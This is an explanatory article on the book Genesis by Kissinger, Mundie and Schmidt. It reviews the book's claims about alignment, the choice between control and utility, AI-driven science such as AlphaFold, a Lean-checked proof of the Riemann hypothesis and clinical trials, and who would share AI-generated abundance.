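# "Genesis" by Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt: its claims about AI, science and prosperity, and how reviewers received them

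## The book, its authors and where its hopeful chapters fit

*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* (2024) is a book by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. It is about what would happen to politics, war, wealth and knowledge once artificial intelligence (AI) surpassed human intelligence. Much of the text consists of warnings. Two of the eight chapters, "Prosperity" and "Science", present the hopeful argument that AI could speed up discovery and bring about abundance, in which goods and services are so cheap and plentiful that scarcity no longer governs most people's lives.

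### A posthumous book

Kissinger died on November 29, 2023, at 100. Little, Brown published the book on November 19, 2024, and in its announcement, *GENESIS* (2024), linked the date to the first anniversary of his death. John Murray published the British edition.

It is not entirely clear how much of the text Kissinger wrote. In the review *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Losey, a practicing lawyer, describes a March 2025 talk in which Schmidt said that Kissinger led the writing and editing and finished the last chapter in the week before he died. The Washington Times (2024), which had an advance copy, reported that Schmidt and Mundie completed the manuscript after his death, at his request. Both accounts can be true, since Kissinger may have left a full draft that the others then revised.

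Eleanor Runde also has a "with" credit on the title page, and Smith calls her the editor in *Genesis*, a review on the Times of Israel's blogs. According to Just Security's *Eleanor Runde*, she studied at Yale Law School and won a fellowship for research on international data governance. Niall Ferguson, the historian and Kissinger's biographer, wrote the foreword, in which he compares AI with nuclear fission.

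In his foreword, which appears in translation in the Czech edition (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's *Genesis*, 2025), Ferguson credits the book's optimism to the two technologists, Mundie and Schmidt, and hears Kissinger in its recurring warnings. This is plausible and would make "Prosperity" and "Science" mostly the work of Mundie and Schmidt, but it is a biographer's reading. Losey quotes a passage from "Prosperity" in which all three men jointly declare their belief that AI could raise human wealth, so Kissinger put his name to the optimism too.

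### The three authors

Kissinger first became widely known for *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957), a book on how states might fight a limited war in the nuclear age. He later served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. He turned to AI in his nineties, after Schmidt persuaded him to attend a lecture on it at the 2016 Bilderberg meeting, a private conference of politicians and executives. In his last year he wrote an article on AI arms control with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and, according to the Nixon Foundation, tried to start talks between the United States and China on limiting AI weapons.

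Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011. He has since founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with America's long-term position in AI, and he and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences, which funds research. He was also Kissinger's guide to AI and, according to Losey, introduced Kissinger to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

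Mundie spent 22 years at Microsoft and left in 2014. Hachette Book Group's *Henry A Kissinger*, a page of author biographies from the publisher's parent company, lists him as an adviser to Microsoft and as an investor in and adviser to young companies in AI, biotechnology, fusion energy and materials science. These are among the fields where he expects AI to do the most good. In Marketplace's interview *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), he described working with OpenAI on long-term policy from about 2019 and then spending about four years on a general design for controlling AI. He said parts of the book are a high-level version of that work.

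Kissinger did not share his collaborators' confidence in their own profession, and some of that disagreement remains in the book. Schmidt told Walter Isaacson, in PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024), that Kissinger took up AI because he was convinced that technologists like Schmidt "should not be making these decisions". At a launch event (Princeton University, *Eric Schmidt ’76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation*), Schmidt recalled that when he made optimistic statements, Kissinger replied that they were all inconsistent with the historical record.

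### From *The Age of AI* to *Genesis*

Kissinger and Schmidt had already written a book about AI, *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* (2021), with Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kumar, who reviewed this primer for a psychology newsletter, found it full of definitions and basic terminology for people who knew little about AI. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) took its message to be that the age of AI had already begun and that AI would challenge the primacy of human reason.

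OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two books, letting millions of people try for themselves what the first book had described. In the talk that Losey reports, Schmidt said that Amodei invited Kissinger to set one of Anthropic's models a task, and that Kissinger asked it to design a new religion that would spread rapidly. According to Schmidt, the model's detailed plan convinced Kissinger of the technology's full power.

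Mundie, another industry veteran, replaced Huttenlocher, an academic, for the second book, and he already had a worked-out scheme for governing AI. The tone also changed. A reviewer at DigFin, a financial technology site, thought the 2021 book worthy but cautious and unimaginative, and preferred *Genesis* for its readiness to ask "what if". *Genesis* more or less assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, will arrive.

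Ferguson's foreword shows this freer manner in its list of six ways a race to build superintelligence might end. In one, the companies that own AI gather enough economic, military and political power to dominate everyone else. In another, AI has its deepest and most lasting effects through religions rather than states. In a third, small groups or tribes run weaker but still considerable AI of their own because someone released the software openly. The foreword gives no probabilities for these scenarios, and the hopeful chapters need to be read the same way. When *Genesis* says AI "could" do something, it is mostly claiming that the thing is possible.

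### Where "Prosperity" and "Science" stand

The book has three parts with biblical or botanical titles. The chapters below are from the contents page, and each length is the number of pages from one chapter's opening page to the next.

| Part | Chapter | Opens on page | Length in pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. In the Beginning | 1. Discovery | 9 | 28 |
| | 2. The Brain | 37 | 26 |
| | 3. Reality | 63 | 18 |
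| II. The Four Branches | 4. Politics | 81 | 28 |
| | 5. Security | 109 | 28 |
| | 6. Prosperity | 137 | 24 |
| | 7. Science | 161 | 22 |
| III. The Tree of Life | 8. Strategy | 183 | 30 |

The main text is about 216 pages long, including a short introduction and a six-page conclusion. The chapters "Prosperity" and "Science" take up about 46 of those pages, a little over a fifth.

The order of the chapters matters to the argument. "Genesis" begins with polymaths, people of exceptional range such as Leonardo da Vinci, and asks what happens when a machine gives everyone access to that range. It then covers four areas of life that AI would change, with government and war before wealth and knowledge. The chapters before "Prosperity" introduce the idea of AI as a philosopher-king, an absolute but wise ruler, and the prospect of an arms race in intelligence. "Strategy" follows the hopeful chapters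 and asks what people would have to do to survive alongside such machines. It presents the choice as "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt consider implants and genetic redesign, but they judge extreme changes to the human body generally undesirable and prefer to make the machines more human.

### The two alignment problems

In the introduction, the authors ask whether people will choose their own objectives and use AI to reach them, or let AI help choose the objectives. Either way, they write, humanity has two "alignment" problems to solve. Technical alignment means making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. Diplomatic alignment is the book's term for getting people and nations to agree about AI.

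Researchers usually use "alignment" to mean only the technical problem. The authors' addition is useful because an engineer who wants a machine to follow human values has to know whose values. In passages that The Washington Times quotes, the authors deny that good and evil are self-evident and reject letting one culture dictate the morality of machines that another relies on. Machines would therefore have to learn different rules for each country, and ideally for each user, within baseline constraints that people would have to negotiate. Schmidt ran into the same difficulty when he discussed the philosopher-king in Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), where the question was who gets to write the constitution an AI would govern by.

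Mundie's technical proposal is to use AI to govern AI. He told Marketplace that human-written guidelines and inspections of individual models would not be enough, and that the only solution was to have an AI, with its command of many fields at once, adjudicate such questions. In a Seattle talk, summarized in the Institute for Systems Biology's *From 'Genesis' to Reality*, he proposed using "doxa", a society's fundamental values, to guide the machines' behavior. But the supervising AI must itself be trustworthy, so the scheme moves the alignment problem to the supervisor without removing it. Mundie grants that it "leads you to a whole other set of questions", and says that he and others have built prototypes.

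The book's diplomatic proposals look even harder to carry out. The reviewer in The Spectator's *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (2025) describes two of them, an international body that would license and regulate AI production facilities and an agreement between the United States and China to manage the dangers jointly. The reviewer doubts that such a body could enforce its rules, and asks whether it would hand the benefits of AI to governments that use the technology to suppress dissent. Schmidt himself gave reason for doubt when, less than a month after publication, he told Isaacson that there was "just no scenario" for developing AI with China in a shared laboratory like CERN, the physics center near Geneva. He still favored narrower agreements. According to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), a summary of his discussion with Allison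 at Harvard, both men wanted the two countries to leave decisions about using weapons to humans.

Toward the end of the book, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt write that they would rather have no artificial general intelligence, a machine with all the abilities of a human mind or more, than even one that is not aligned with human interests. Marketplace's interviewer asked Mundie why he did not then want to shut the work down. He replied that a shutdown would have to bind every actor on the planet, and that anything less was "a lost cause". So even the cautious option requires diplomatic alignment. The hopeful chapters require both kinds of alignment, because a machine must pursue the cures or wealth that people want from it, and people must agree on who receives them.

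### Control or utility

Another problem would remain even if AI systems worked as intended. In the conclusion, the authors describe the dilemma behind much of the book as "the excruciating choice between control and utility". It arises because people often cannot follow how an AI reaches its results, which specialists call the explainability problem. People who insist on understanding a recommendation before acting on it keep control, but they lose time and give up whatever only the machine can detect. If they act on it without examining it, they get the full benefit but no longer really make the decision themselves.

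Schmidt gives two concrete examples in a podcast interview, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt on AI* (Thoman, 2024). In the first, a single computer directs every car in New York so that traffic flows perfectly, but a woman in labor finds that her car has no button for going faster than everyone else. In the second, a ship's captain has 29 seconds to respond to an incoming missile, and the system recommends firing. The decision is formally the captain's, but Schmidt expects that almost any captain would press the button. Engineers could fix the traffic problem by adding the missing button. The ship example is more troubling, because events move too fast for the captain to use the control that the rules provide.

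In "Security" the authors lean toward utility. They suggest that AI may be better than people at keeping a balance of power, and that rivals might accept a machine's impartiality as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator. In "Strategy" they lean toward control, and want humans to "retain and exercise the power of conscious choice". The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since people can consciously choose to delegate, but the authors don't say where delegation should stop, and ask in their conclusion who will decide.

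In the "Security" passages that Losey quotes, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt predict that people will accept machine superiority more readily in matters of safety than in science and scholarship, where it displaces them from work they value. This bears on the book's hopeful chapters. In science, benefiting from AI means accepting discoveries that nobody can explain. In economic life, it may mean living well from production in which people have little part.

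### What a reader can check

For anyone without a copy, reviews are the best public record of the book's wording. Losey gives the longest extracts, with page numbers, from "Security", "Prosperity", "Strategy" and the conclusion. DigFin's reviewer quotes the two alignment problems and the choice between control and utility in full, and The Washington Times quotes passages on redesigning humans and teaching machines morality. Ferguson quotes more of the book in the foreword, but the Czech text is a translation, so it can't be used to check the exact English wording.

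Mundie and Schmidt, the surviving authors, have talked about the book at length. Their interviews are good evidence of what they believe but weaker evidence of what they wrote, especially where they go into more detail than any quoted passage. Kissinger left no interviews about the finished book. He appears to explain it in the promotional video, but Futurism's *Are we doomed?* reported that the voice is AI-generated.

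Losey quotes several sentences from "Prosperity", one of the two hopeful chapters, with their page numbers. They include the authors' answer to the fear that people without work would become passive. He quotes nothing from "Science", the other hopeful chapter, so an account of it has to rely more on other reviewers' summaries and on Schmidt and Mundie's public statements.

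## What the book claims AI will do for science

The book's case for AI in science has four premises. The list is a reconstruction, and the chapter may present them in a different order.

1. Living bodies and the climate are too complex for any human mind.
2. AI can find the structure in them.
3. People can trust what AI finds enough to act on it.
4. People will use the findings well.

Most of the book's examples concern what AI could find. Its warnings concern trust and use.

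### Bodies and climates as problems too big for people

Mundie told Worth that human biology is too complicated for humans "and I think it will always be". In an interview published by Mind Matters (2023), he asked whether a machine could learn a model of biology too complicated for people to write down.

Mundie means that even all biologists together will never have a full theory they understand. This goes further than saying that no one person can keep a whole body's chemistry in mind, which is easy to accept. No one engineer keeps a whole airliner in mind either, but teams still build them. Biologists' failure to find a full theory so far can't prove Mundie right, though the modesty of leading biologists gives his claim some support. Noema's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026), a report on conversations with the geneticist Craig Venter and the gene-editing pioneer Jennifer Doudna, describes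 such researchers as fully aware of how little they know. But some of what they don't know has never been measured, and a more powerful machine would lack those measurements too.

The climate is complex in a different way. Physicists know the main equations for how air, water and heat move, but no computer can simulate every cloud. AI that found shortcuts in the calculation would help a great deal, and people would still understand the underlying physics.

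### What AlphaFold does for a biologist

In a passage that Smith quotes, *Genesis* says AI can "evaluate the effects of millions of potential choices" by rapidly selecting, testing and reselecting. The best evidence that such machines can find structure in biology is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In his foreword, Ferguson considers AlphaFold a much more fundamental break than ChatGPT.

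A protein is a chain of amino acids, sometimes thousands of them, that folds into a shape that helps determine its function. Working out a single shape can take years of finicky experiments, according to Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*. In July 2022, DeepMind published predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins, almost every one known to biology and more than 200 times the number available before (Fortune, 2022).

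Suppose a biologist suspects that a certain protein drives a disease. She can read its amino acid sequence from the gene, then look up the predicted shape or run AlphaFold herself. The program compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species, because amino acids that change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein. It combines this evidence with patterns learned from the structures that laboratories had already worked out, about 194,000 since the early 1970s. The biologist gets a three-dimensional model and a score estimating how reliable each part is.

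She can then look for a pocket on the protein's surface where a small molecule might fit, since most drugs are small molecules that work by binding to something in the body. Chemists can use a computer to search for molecules that fit the pocket and make the most promising ones first.

Experiments have to settle nearly everything after that. The predicted shape may be wrong around the pocket, or the protein may change shape when a molecule binds. Even a molecule that binds well may do nothing for the disease if the biologist suspected the wrong protein. The molecule may also fail to reach the right tissue, or poison the liver. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said of drug design on Google DeepMind's podcast that "it can't all be protein structure determination".

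At his Seattle talk, according to ISB, Mundie suggested that AI might compress decades of scientific progress into a much shorter period. AlphaFold, for example, turns years of work on a protein's shape into a quick search. But the time AI can save is limited, because doctors testing a drug still have to wait to see how the disease progresses in their patients. A treatment meant to prevent illness over twenty years may need many years of testing.

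### The book's other cases

**Preventive and personalized medicine.** Mundie told Worth that doctors would use AI and molecular biology to test early in life whether people would get a particular condition, and tell them how to prevent it. Schmidt said at Princeton University that he expected "a Cambrian explosion of medical solutions" and mentioned precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual. Jim Heath, president of the Institute for Systems Biology, who interviewed Mundie in Seattle, said AI had helped his lab diagnose immune diseases more accurately and find new targets for treatment.

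Mundie's plan requires both a prediction and a remedy, and sometimes only one is available. For decades, people have been able to learn from a genetic test whether they will develop Huntington's disease, but they have had no way to prevent it.

According to Publishers Weekly's review, *Genesis* suggests that AI might extend lifespans by editing genomes. But in a passage from "Strategy" that Losey quotes, the book also warns that upgrading ourselves biologically "might backfire to become a greater limitation on ourselves". It is consistent to favor repairing a faulty gene and oppose redesigning a healthy person, but an edit that gives a healthy person twenty more years is hard to classify as either repair or redesign.

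**Climate and energy.** The publisher's summary lists climate change among the crises that AI will help address. Schmidt said at Princeton that fission, fusion and electricity transmission all need new materials, which AI would develop. So far, AI has produced more results in forecasting. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika of Google wrote in Fortune (2026) that the company could predict river floods six or more days ahead in over 150 countries, and that the Indian government had sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers. They also conceded that progress "remains uneven" because many scientists lack resources and infrastructure.

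Forecasts like these help people prepare for the weather, but they don't slow global warming. Removing carbon dioxide from the air would slow it, and AI might find a material that captures the gas cheaply, though somebody would still have to build, power and pay for the capture plants.

**Synthetic substitutes.** Publishers Weekly's reviewer also reports the idea that AI could raise living standards by devising cheap "synthetic substitutes" for resources such as oil and gas. In an earlier essay for Time, Schmidt had similarly hoped for renewable substitutes for plastic and better ways to produce and store energy. Oil is both a raw material and a source of energy. AI might well help chemists find a good replacement for oil in plastics, but a synthetic fuel is harder to make cheaply, because making it takes at least as much energy as it later releases. The fuel can't be cheaper than the electricity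 or heat that goes into it, so this hope depends on the one about producing energy.

*Genesis* even considers first contact with alien life, according to the New York Journal of Books' reviewer. Mundie also raised the subject with Worth, wondering what would become of nation-states if "interplanetary neighbors start showing up". This is the book's most speculative case, because AI can search telescope data for anything unusual but has no confirmed example of life beyond Earth to learn from. AlphaFold, by comparison, had 194,000 solved protein structures.

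### Information without explanation

The New York Journal of Books' reviewer picks out "information without explanation", the book's phrase for AI results that people can use but cannot explain. AlphaFold is a mild example, since it gives a protein's shape but no reason a person could follow for why the chain folds that way.

Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt fear that if most knowledge came from AI without an explanation, it might "catalyze a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", a passage quoted by Publishers Weekly. Ferguson traces the worry to Kissinger's 2018 essay on how the Enlightenment ends. *The New Human-Machine World* (Berkowitz, 2023), a comment on a later essay by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, describes the Enlightenment as having raised transparency over authority and science over opinion. Scientists are supposed to accept a result because others can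 examine the evidence and the reasoning. If a machine is usually right but nobody can follow its reasoning, people may start to accept its results because they came from the machine. DigFin's reviewer compares this deference to divine right. Smith quotes a related warning about "diminished inquisitiveness" as people hand over more of the search for knowledge.

The loss of curiosity seems to me a question of habit, and understanding might become rarer even if every result were correct.

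The fear of authority is different, because it rests on the assumption that people who can't follow a result have no other way to check it. Patients took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, but they had good evidence that it did.

### A proof that no person has followed

Mathematics produced a very clear test of this in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all of the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

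Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a language for proofs in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks the steps. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved this exact statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and reported them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the results depended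 only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

Experts still had to read the short statement of the theorem and make sure it meant what it should, but computers could check the millions of lines below it. Nobody had to trust Claude or Anthropic, because anyone with enough computing power could repeat the checks.

The explanation is still missing. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers, but its 265-page draft of November 22 reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements without proving any of them outright. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. So mathematicians have information without explanation about one of their most famous problems, but they haven't had to submit to an unexplained authority. The book's fear requires the lack of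 an independent check as well as the lack of an explanation.

### What medicine and climate science have instead

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean. A theorem follows from axioms, but nobody can write down axioms that imply a drug is safe. The nearest thing is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the new treatment. Like a proof checker, a trial can support a result that nobody can explain, but it gives only a probability, and only for people like those who took part.

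A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening is a good example. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually only the high-risk images went to two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

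The researchers also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, because these include the dangerous ones that screening missed. These cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists find more cancers with less work, but it doesn't show that fewer women will die. Helping radiologists find cancers is also a much narrower task than building the complete model of human biology that Mundie wants.

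Drugs designed with AI are at an earlier stage. In November 2024, when *Genesis* came out, Google DeepMind (2024) described them as still in development. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported a promising result in Nature Medicine from a trial of rentosertib in 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the drug's target protein and design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. But the high-dose group had only 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. The result justifies a larger trial but doesn't yet show that the drug works.

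Climate scientists can check some predictions much better than others. A flood forecast can be checked within days, and after enough floods the forecasters know how often they are wrong. Projections for 2100 have no such record, and there is no second Earth to use as a control. Researchers can test a model against past climates, but they also rely on physical reasons for thinking it will hold in conditions nobody has observed. It would therefore be a serious problem if an AI recommended a large intervention in the climate and nobody understood why, because the recommendation couldn't be fully tested without carrying it out.

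### Warheads and reactors

Mundie and Schmidt accept that even a finding that passes every check can be used for bad purposes. In an interview with Salvi (2024), published as *Machines Are Surpassing Humans in Intelligence*, Mundie warned that many of the tools that improve lives can also do harm. *Reimagining Science* (2023), on Frank Diana's blog, quotes a 2023 prediction about AI and science that Schmidt began with the words "If we play our cards right".

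Ferguson doubts that people will use AI only for good. In his foreword he agrees that it already benefits medicine, but notes that the twentieth century had antibiotics and new vaccines as well as two world wars and the Holocaust. He also cites nuclear fission, which German chemists discovered in 1938. Scientists needed little more than five years to build the first atomic bomb, but the first nuclear power plant did not start up until 1951. Today the world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads and 436 working power reactors.

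The two totals are a crude measure of good and harm, because one reactor can supply a large city for decades and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Ferguson gives a more telling measure, nuclear power's share of world electricity production, which he says fell from 15.5% in 1996 to 8.6% in 2022, partly because governments overreacted to a few accidents. People can also fail to use a discovery well by neglecting its benefits, and they could neglect a cure or a clean fuel found by AI in the same way.

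A nuclear reactor costs billions and needs a government's permission, whereas any biologist can look up a protein in AlphaFold's database. Both useful and dangerous results from AI can therefore spread much faster than nuclear power did. This both helps and hurts the book's case. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls his own analogy "admittedly imperfect", but also reports a leading technologist's fear that a model without safeguards could devise a lethal biological weapon, a kind of "respiratory AIDS". Such a weapon would require much the same knowledge of proteins and genomes as the cures that Mundie and Schmidt hope for.

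## What the book claims about abundance and who would share it

The chapter on "Prosperity" makes two separate claims, one about growth, meaning an increase in what the economy produces, and one about inclusion, meaning how widely people share the gains. A cure or a cheap new material makes the world richer, but an economy can grow for years while most households get no richer. Abundance requires both growth and inclusion, because cheap and plentiful goods change little for people who still can't afford them.

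Genesis makes a cautious claim about growth. Losey quotes the shared belief of Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt that AI "could conceivably be harnessed to generate a new base-line" of wealth and well-being. Ferguson's foreword is bolder, saying that Mundie and Schmidt expect people to be able to do this soon. He also reports their hope that AI will ease or even end the burdens of work and class, and with them the conflicts that trouble humanity. They further hope, he writes, that AI might level living standards regardless of race, sex, nationality, birthplace or family, a kind of inclusion that growth alone would not guarantee.

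### From plentiful intelligence to cheap goods

*Genesis* argues, roughly, that an economy's output depends on how well people solve problems, such as designing a factory or finding a better material, and that good problem-solvers are scarce. In its account, AI makes problem-solving plentiful, goods and services become cheap because machines design and increasingly make them, and institutions then spread the gains.

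*Genesis* argues in its early pages on polymaths that scarce intelligence holds people back. Mundie explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, Top Traders Unplugged's *The AI Revolution That Will Redefine What It Means to Be Human* (2026). He said large teams can't simply pool what their members know, because the communication required grows with the square of the team's size. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk, and fifty people form 1,225. A machine that has learned every field avoids this problem.

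*Genesis* mostly assumes that AI will become capable enough to create abundance, since it treats superintelligence as a given. It gives examples of how prices could fall, such as the cheap substitutes for oil and gas that Publishers Weekly mentions. It presents the sharing of the gains as a condition for the good outcome rather than a prediction. In the passage that Losey quotes, that outcome follows "if we establish the needed systems for distribution, connection, participation, and education".

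Production is limited by more than a lack of intelligence. Mundie himself said on Top Traders Unplugged that a new American power plant typically waits seven years for a connection to the grid. Engineers already know how to connect one, but permits, queues and a shortage of lines cause delays. A more intelligent AI could shorten the wait only if regulators and grid companies acted on its advice. Mundie thinks fusion will soon make the energy shortage irrelevant, but a fusion plant would also need permits and, in many cases, a grid connection.

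Prices would also fall unevenly. Suppose a house costs $400,000, of which $250,000 is for the land. If AI and robots cut the cost of building by 80%, the house still costs $280,000, only 30% less. Buyers who have grown richer may then bid up the price of the land. Legal advice or software could become almost free in the same economy, because they require little besides skilled work and computing.

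Mundie is more confident about necessities. He told Thoman in *AI Will Transform the World* that he saw no technological reason for today's problems with energy, food and climate to persist beyond the next 30 to 50 years. He also expects that AI and robots will eventually be able to do most types of physical work, and he thinks people would then choose their economic models more freely than ever. That may be true of humanity as a whole, but it leaves open how much say a person with no land, shares or job would have.

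### The Sampo

The chapter uses the *Kalevala*, the Finnish national epic, to show what can go wrong with a source of endless wealth. The smith Ilmarinen forges the Sampo, a magic mill that grinds out flour, salt and money, for Louhi, the ruler of the northern land of Pohjola. Louhi shuts it inside a mountain behind nine locks.

The old singer Väinämöinen later sails north with Ilmarinen and another hero and asks Louhi to share the Sampo. She replies that two people can't share a grouse, nor three a squirrel. Väinämöinen puts her people to sleep with his music, and the heroes carry the Sampo off to their ship. Louhi wakes up, chases them and attacks in the form of a giant bird. In the fight the Sampo falls into the sea and breaks, so neither side has the mill anymore. Väinämöinen gathers the fragments that wash ashore, hoping they will bring his people good fortune.

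According to online summaries of the chapter, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt use the story of the mill to show that abundance leads to conflict when one ruler monopolizes it. The story suits their point because the mill works perfectly and all the trouble comes from who owns it.

Louhi has only one Sampo, but a company can copy an AI model at little cost and let millions of people use it at once, so her excuse about the grouse would not apply to the software. It would apply better to the chips, power stations and land that the software needs. For example, two users can't both run a model at full speed on the same chip at the same time.

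### Owners, companies and people offline

According to the same online summaries, the book predicts that gains will flow mainly to the owners of AI and of scarce assets such as land, unless societies decide otherwise. If a machine replaces a worker, the money that paid the worker goes to the machine's owner or, where competition is strong, to customers through lower prices. Landowners can gain either way, because cheaper goods leave people with more to spend on rent.

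The book also warns that AI companies might gain, as well as money, what Balakrishnan's review for Business Standard quotes it as calling "totalizing" power. In *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, a review for the journal American Diplomacy, Coleman (2025) considers this treatment of corporations perhaps the book's most compelling part. He reports that the authors fear governments, especially democratic ones, will become "enfeebled", and says the book raises the question of whether to regard such companies as quasi-sovereign.

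Schmidt gave a milder version of the warning when speaking for himself. He told the American broadcaster NPR that AI companies were "trying to maximize their revenue" and that society had not agreed on what was right and wrong. He was partly proud to see technology executives on stage at the 2025 presidential inauguration, but also partly concerned, because he wanted political leaders to run the country.

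The power of companies affects who would share in abundance, because a government can share out a company's profits only if it is strong enough to tax the company. Workers have historically had leverage because they could stop production by striking, but they would lose much of it if production no longer required them. Abundance might therefore weaken the people who most need to bargain for a share just as the amount at stake became enormous.

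Access is a more ordinary problem, because a child needs a device and an internet connection to use an AI tutor. Mundie told Top Traders Unplugged that every person, from the youngest age, would be able to have "an unlimited Socratic teacher". Such a teacher would do a lot to make birthplace matter less, since only rich families can now afford a private tutor for every subject.

According to online summaries, the book puts the number of people without internet access in 2023 at more than 2.6 billion. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, now estimates that 2 billion people are offline and 6.3 billion, or 76% of the world, are online. The two totals aren't strictly comparable because the agency revises its past estimates, but access is clearly spreading. It is also very unequal, with 93% of people using the internet in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries.

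Most people who are offline live within reach of a mobile network. ITU reports that 97% of people are covered by at least a 3G network, so even if everyone outside that range is offline, about 1.75 billion of the 2 billion people offline must live within it. Cost is one obstacle. A basic mobile data plan takes 6.1% of average income per person in the least developed countries, three times the target of 2%, and only 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. AI could help somewhat by teaching digital skills or by working through speech for people who can't read, but it can't help someone who has no phone.

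### The sharing schemes

*Genesis* considers several ways to spread the gains. Most of them appear only in the online summaries, which list taxes, shared ownership, direct distribution and temporary exclusive rights.

A government could tax land or the profits of AI companies, and pay the money out or spend it on public services. Land is easier to tax because it can't be moved abroad, while companies can shift profits between countries. Taxes mainly help the citizens of the country that collects them, and most countries have no leading AI company to tax.

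Citizens could own part of the AI companies, directly or through a public fund, and receive dividends. Alaska has a similar fund, built on oil revenue, that pays residents a yearly sum. Ownership gives people a claim on future gains without a new vote on taxes each time. The difficulty is acquiring the shares, because once investors expect those gains, the share price already reflects them.

Smith writes that *Genesis* proposes "distributing divisible units of wealth generated by AI models". The phrase could mean money, tradable shares or an allowance of computing time. A poor family could buy food with money, but computing time would help them only if they could use it or sell it.

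As with patents today, a company could hold exclusive rights to an invention for some years, after which anyone could use it. This rewards the inventor and later lowers prices for everyone, but it gives no income to people who have lost theirs.

Smith's word "propose" suggests more confidence than the authors show elsewhere. In a passage that DigFin's reviewer quotes, they say it is easy to imagine "abstractly and in principle" how AI might create wealth. They then ask, "how, exactly, would AI solve or end poverty", and how it would establish a minimum quality of life worldwide. They leave the question open even assuming that people can invent suitable currencies, markets and policies.

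An AI program could identify poor households and send them money cheaply wherever they have phones and some form of identification, but it could not make taxpayers in rich countries willing to pay for households abroad. A global minimum therefore depends on the agreement among nations that the book calls diplomatic alignment.

In March 2026, the host of Top Traders Unplugged asked Mundie how society should distribute the new wealth. Mundie named none of these schemes and instead compared AI to electricity, which a few people produced at first and others gradually learned to use in new ways. Factory owners first replaced the water wheel with one large motor and only later put a small motor on each machine. He also compared AI models to personal computers and phones, where a handful of platforms support millions of applications. He expects a "much smaller number of people, but maybe not strictly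 a few" to make money in the new economy.

The comparison with electricity is less reassuring than it sounds. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. Most farms got it only after the federal government began lending money to build the lines. Factories that ran on electricity still needed workers, who could demand a share of the gains through their wages. Mundie expects AI to turn intelligence into a commodity and predicts that the displacement of workers will be "quite severe".

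### When output doubles and workers lose

An economy can grow while its workers receive less, as a hypothetical example (not from the book) shows. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and labor's share of income is 60%. Workers receive 60 units, and the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software, receive 40. If AI then doubles output to 200 but labor's share falls to 25%, workers receive 50 units, one-sixth less than before, and owners receive 150.

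Cheaper goods don't rescue the workers in this example, because the units measure what people can actually buy. What happens to them depends on how far labor's share falls:

| Labor's share after output doubles | Workers receive | Owners receive | Change for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 80 | +60 |
| 40% | 80 | 120 | +20 |
| 30% | 60 | 140 | 0 |
| 25% | 50 | 150 | −10 |

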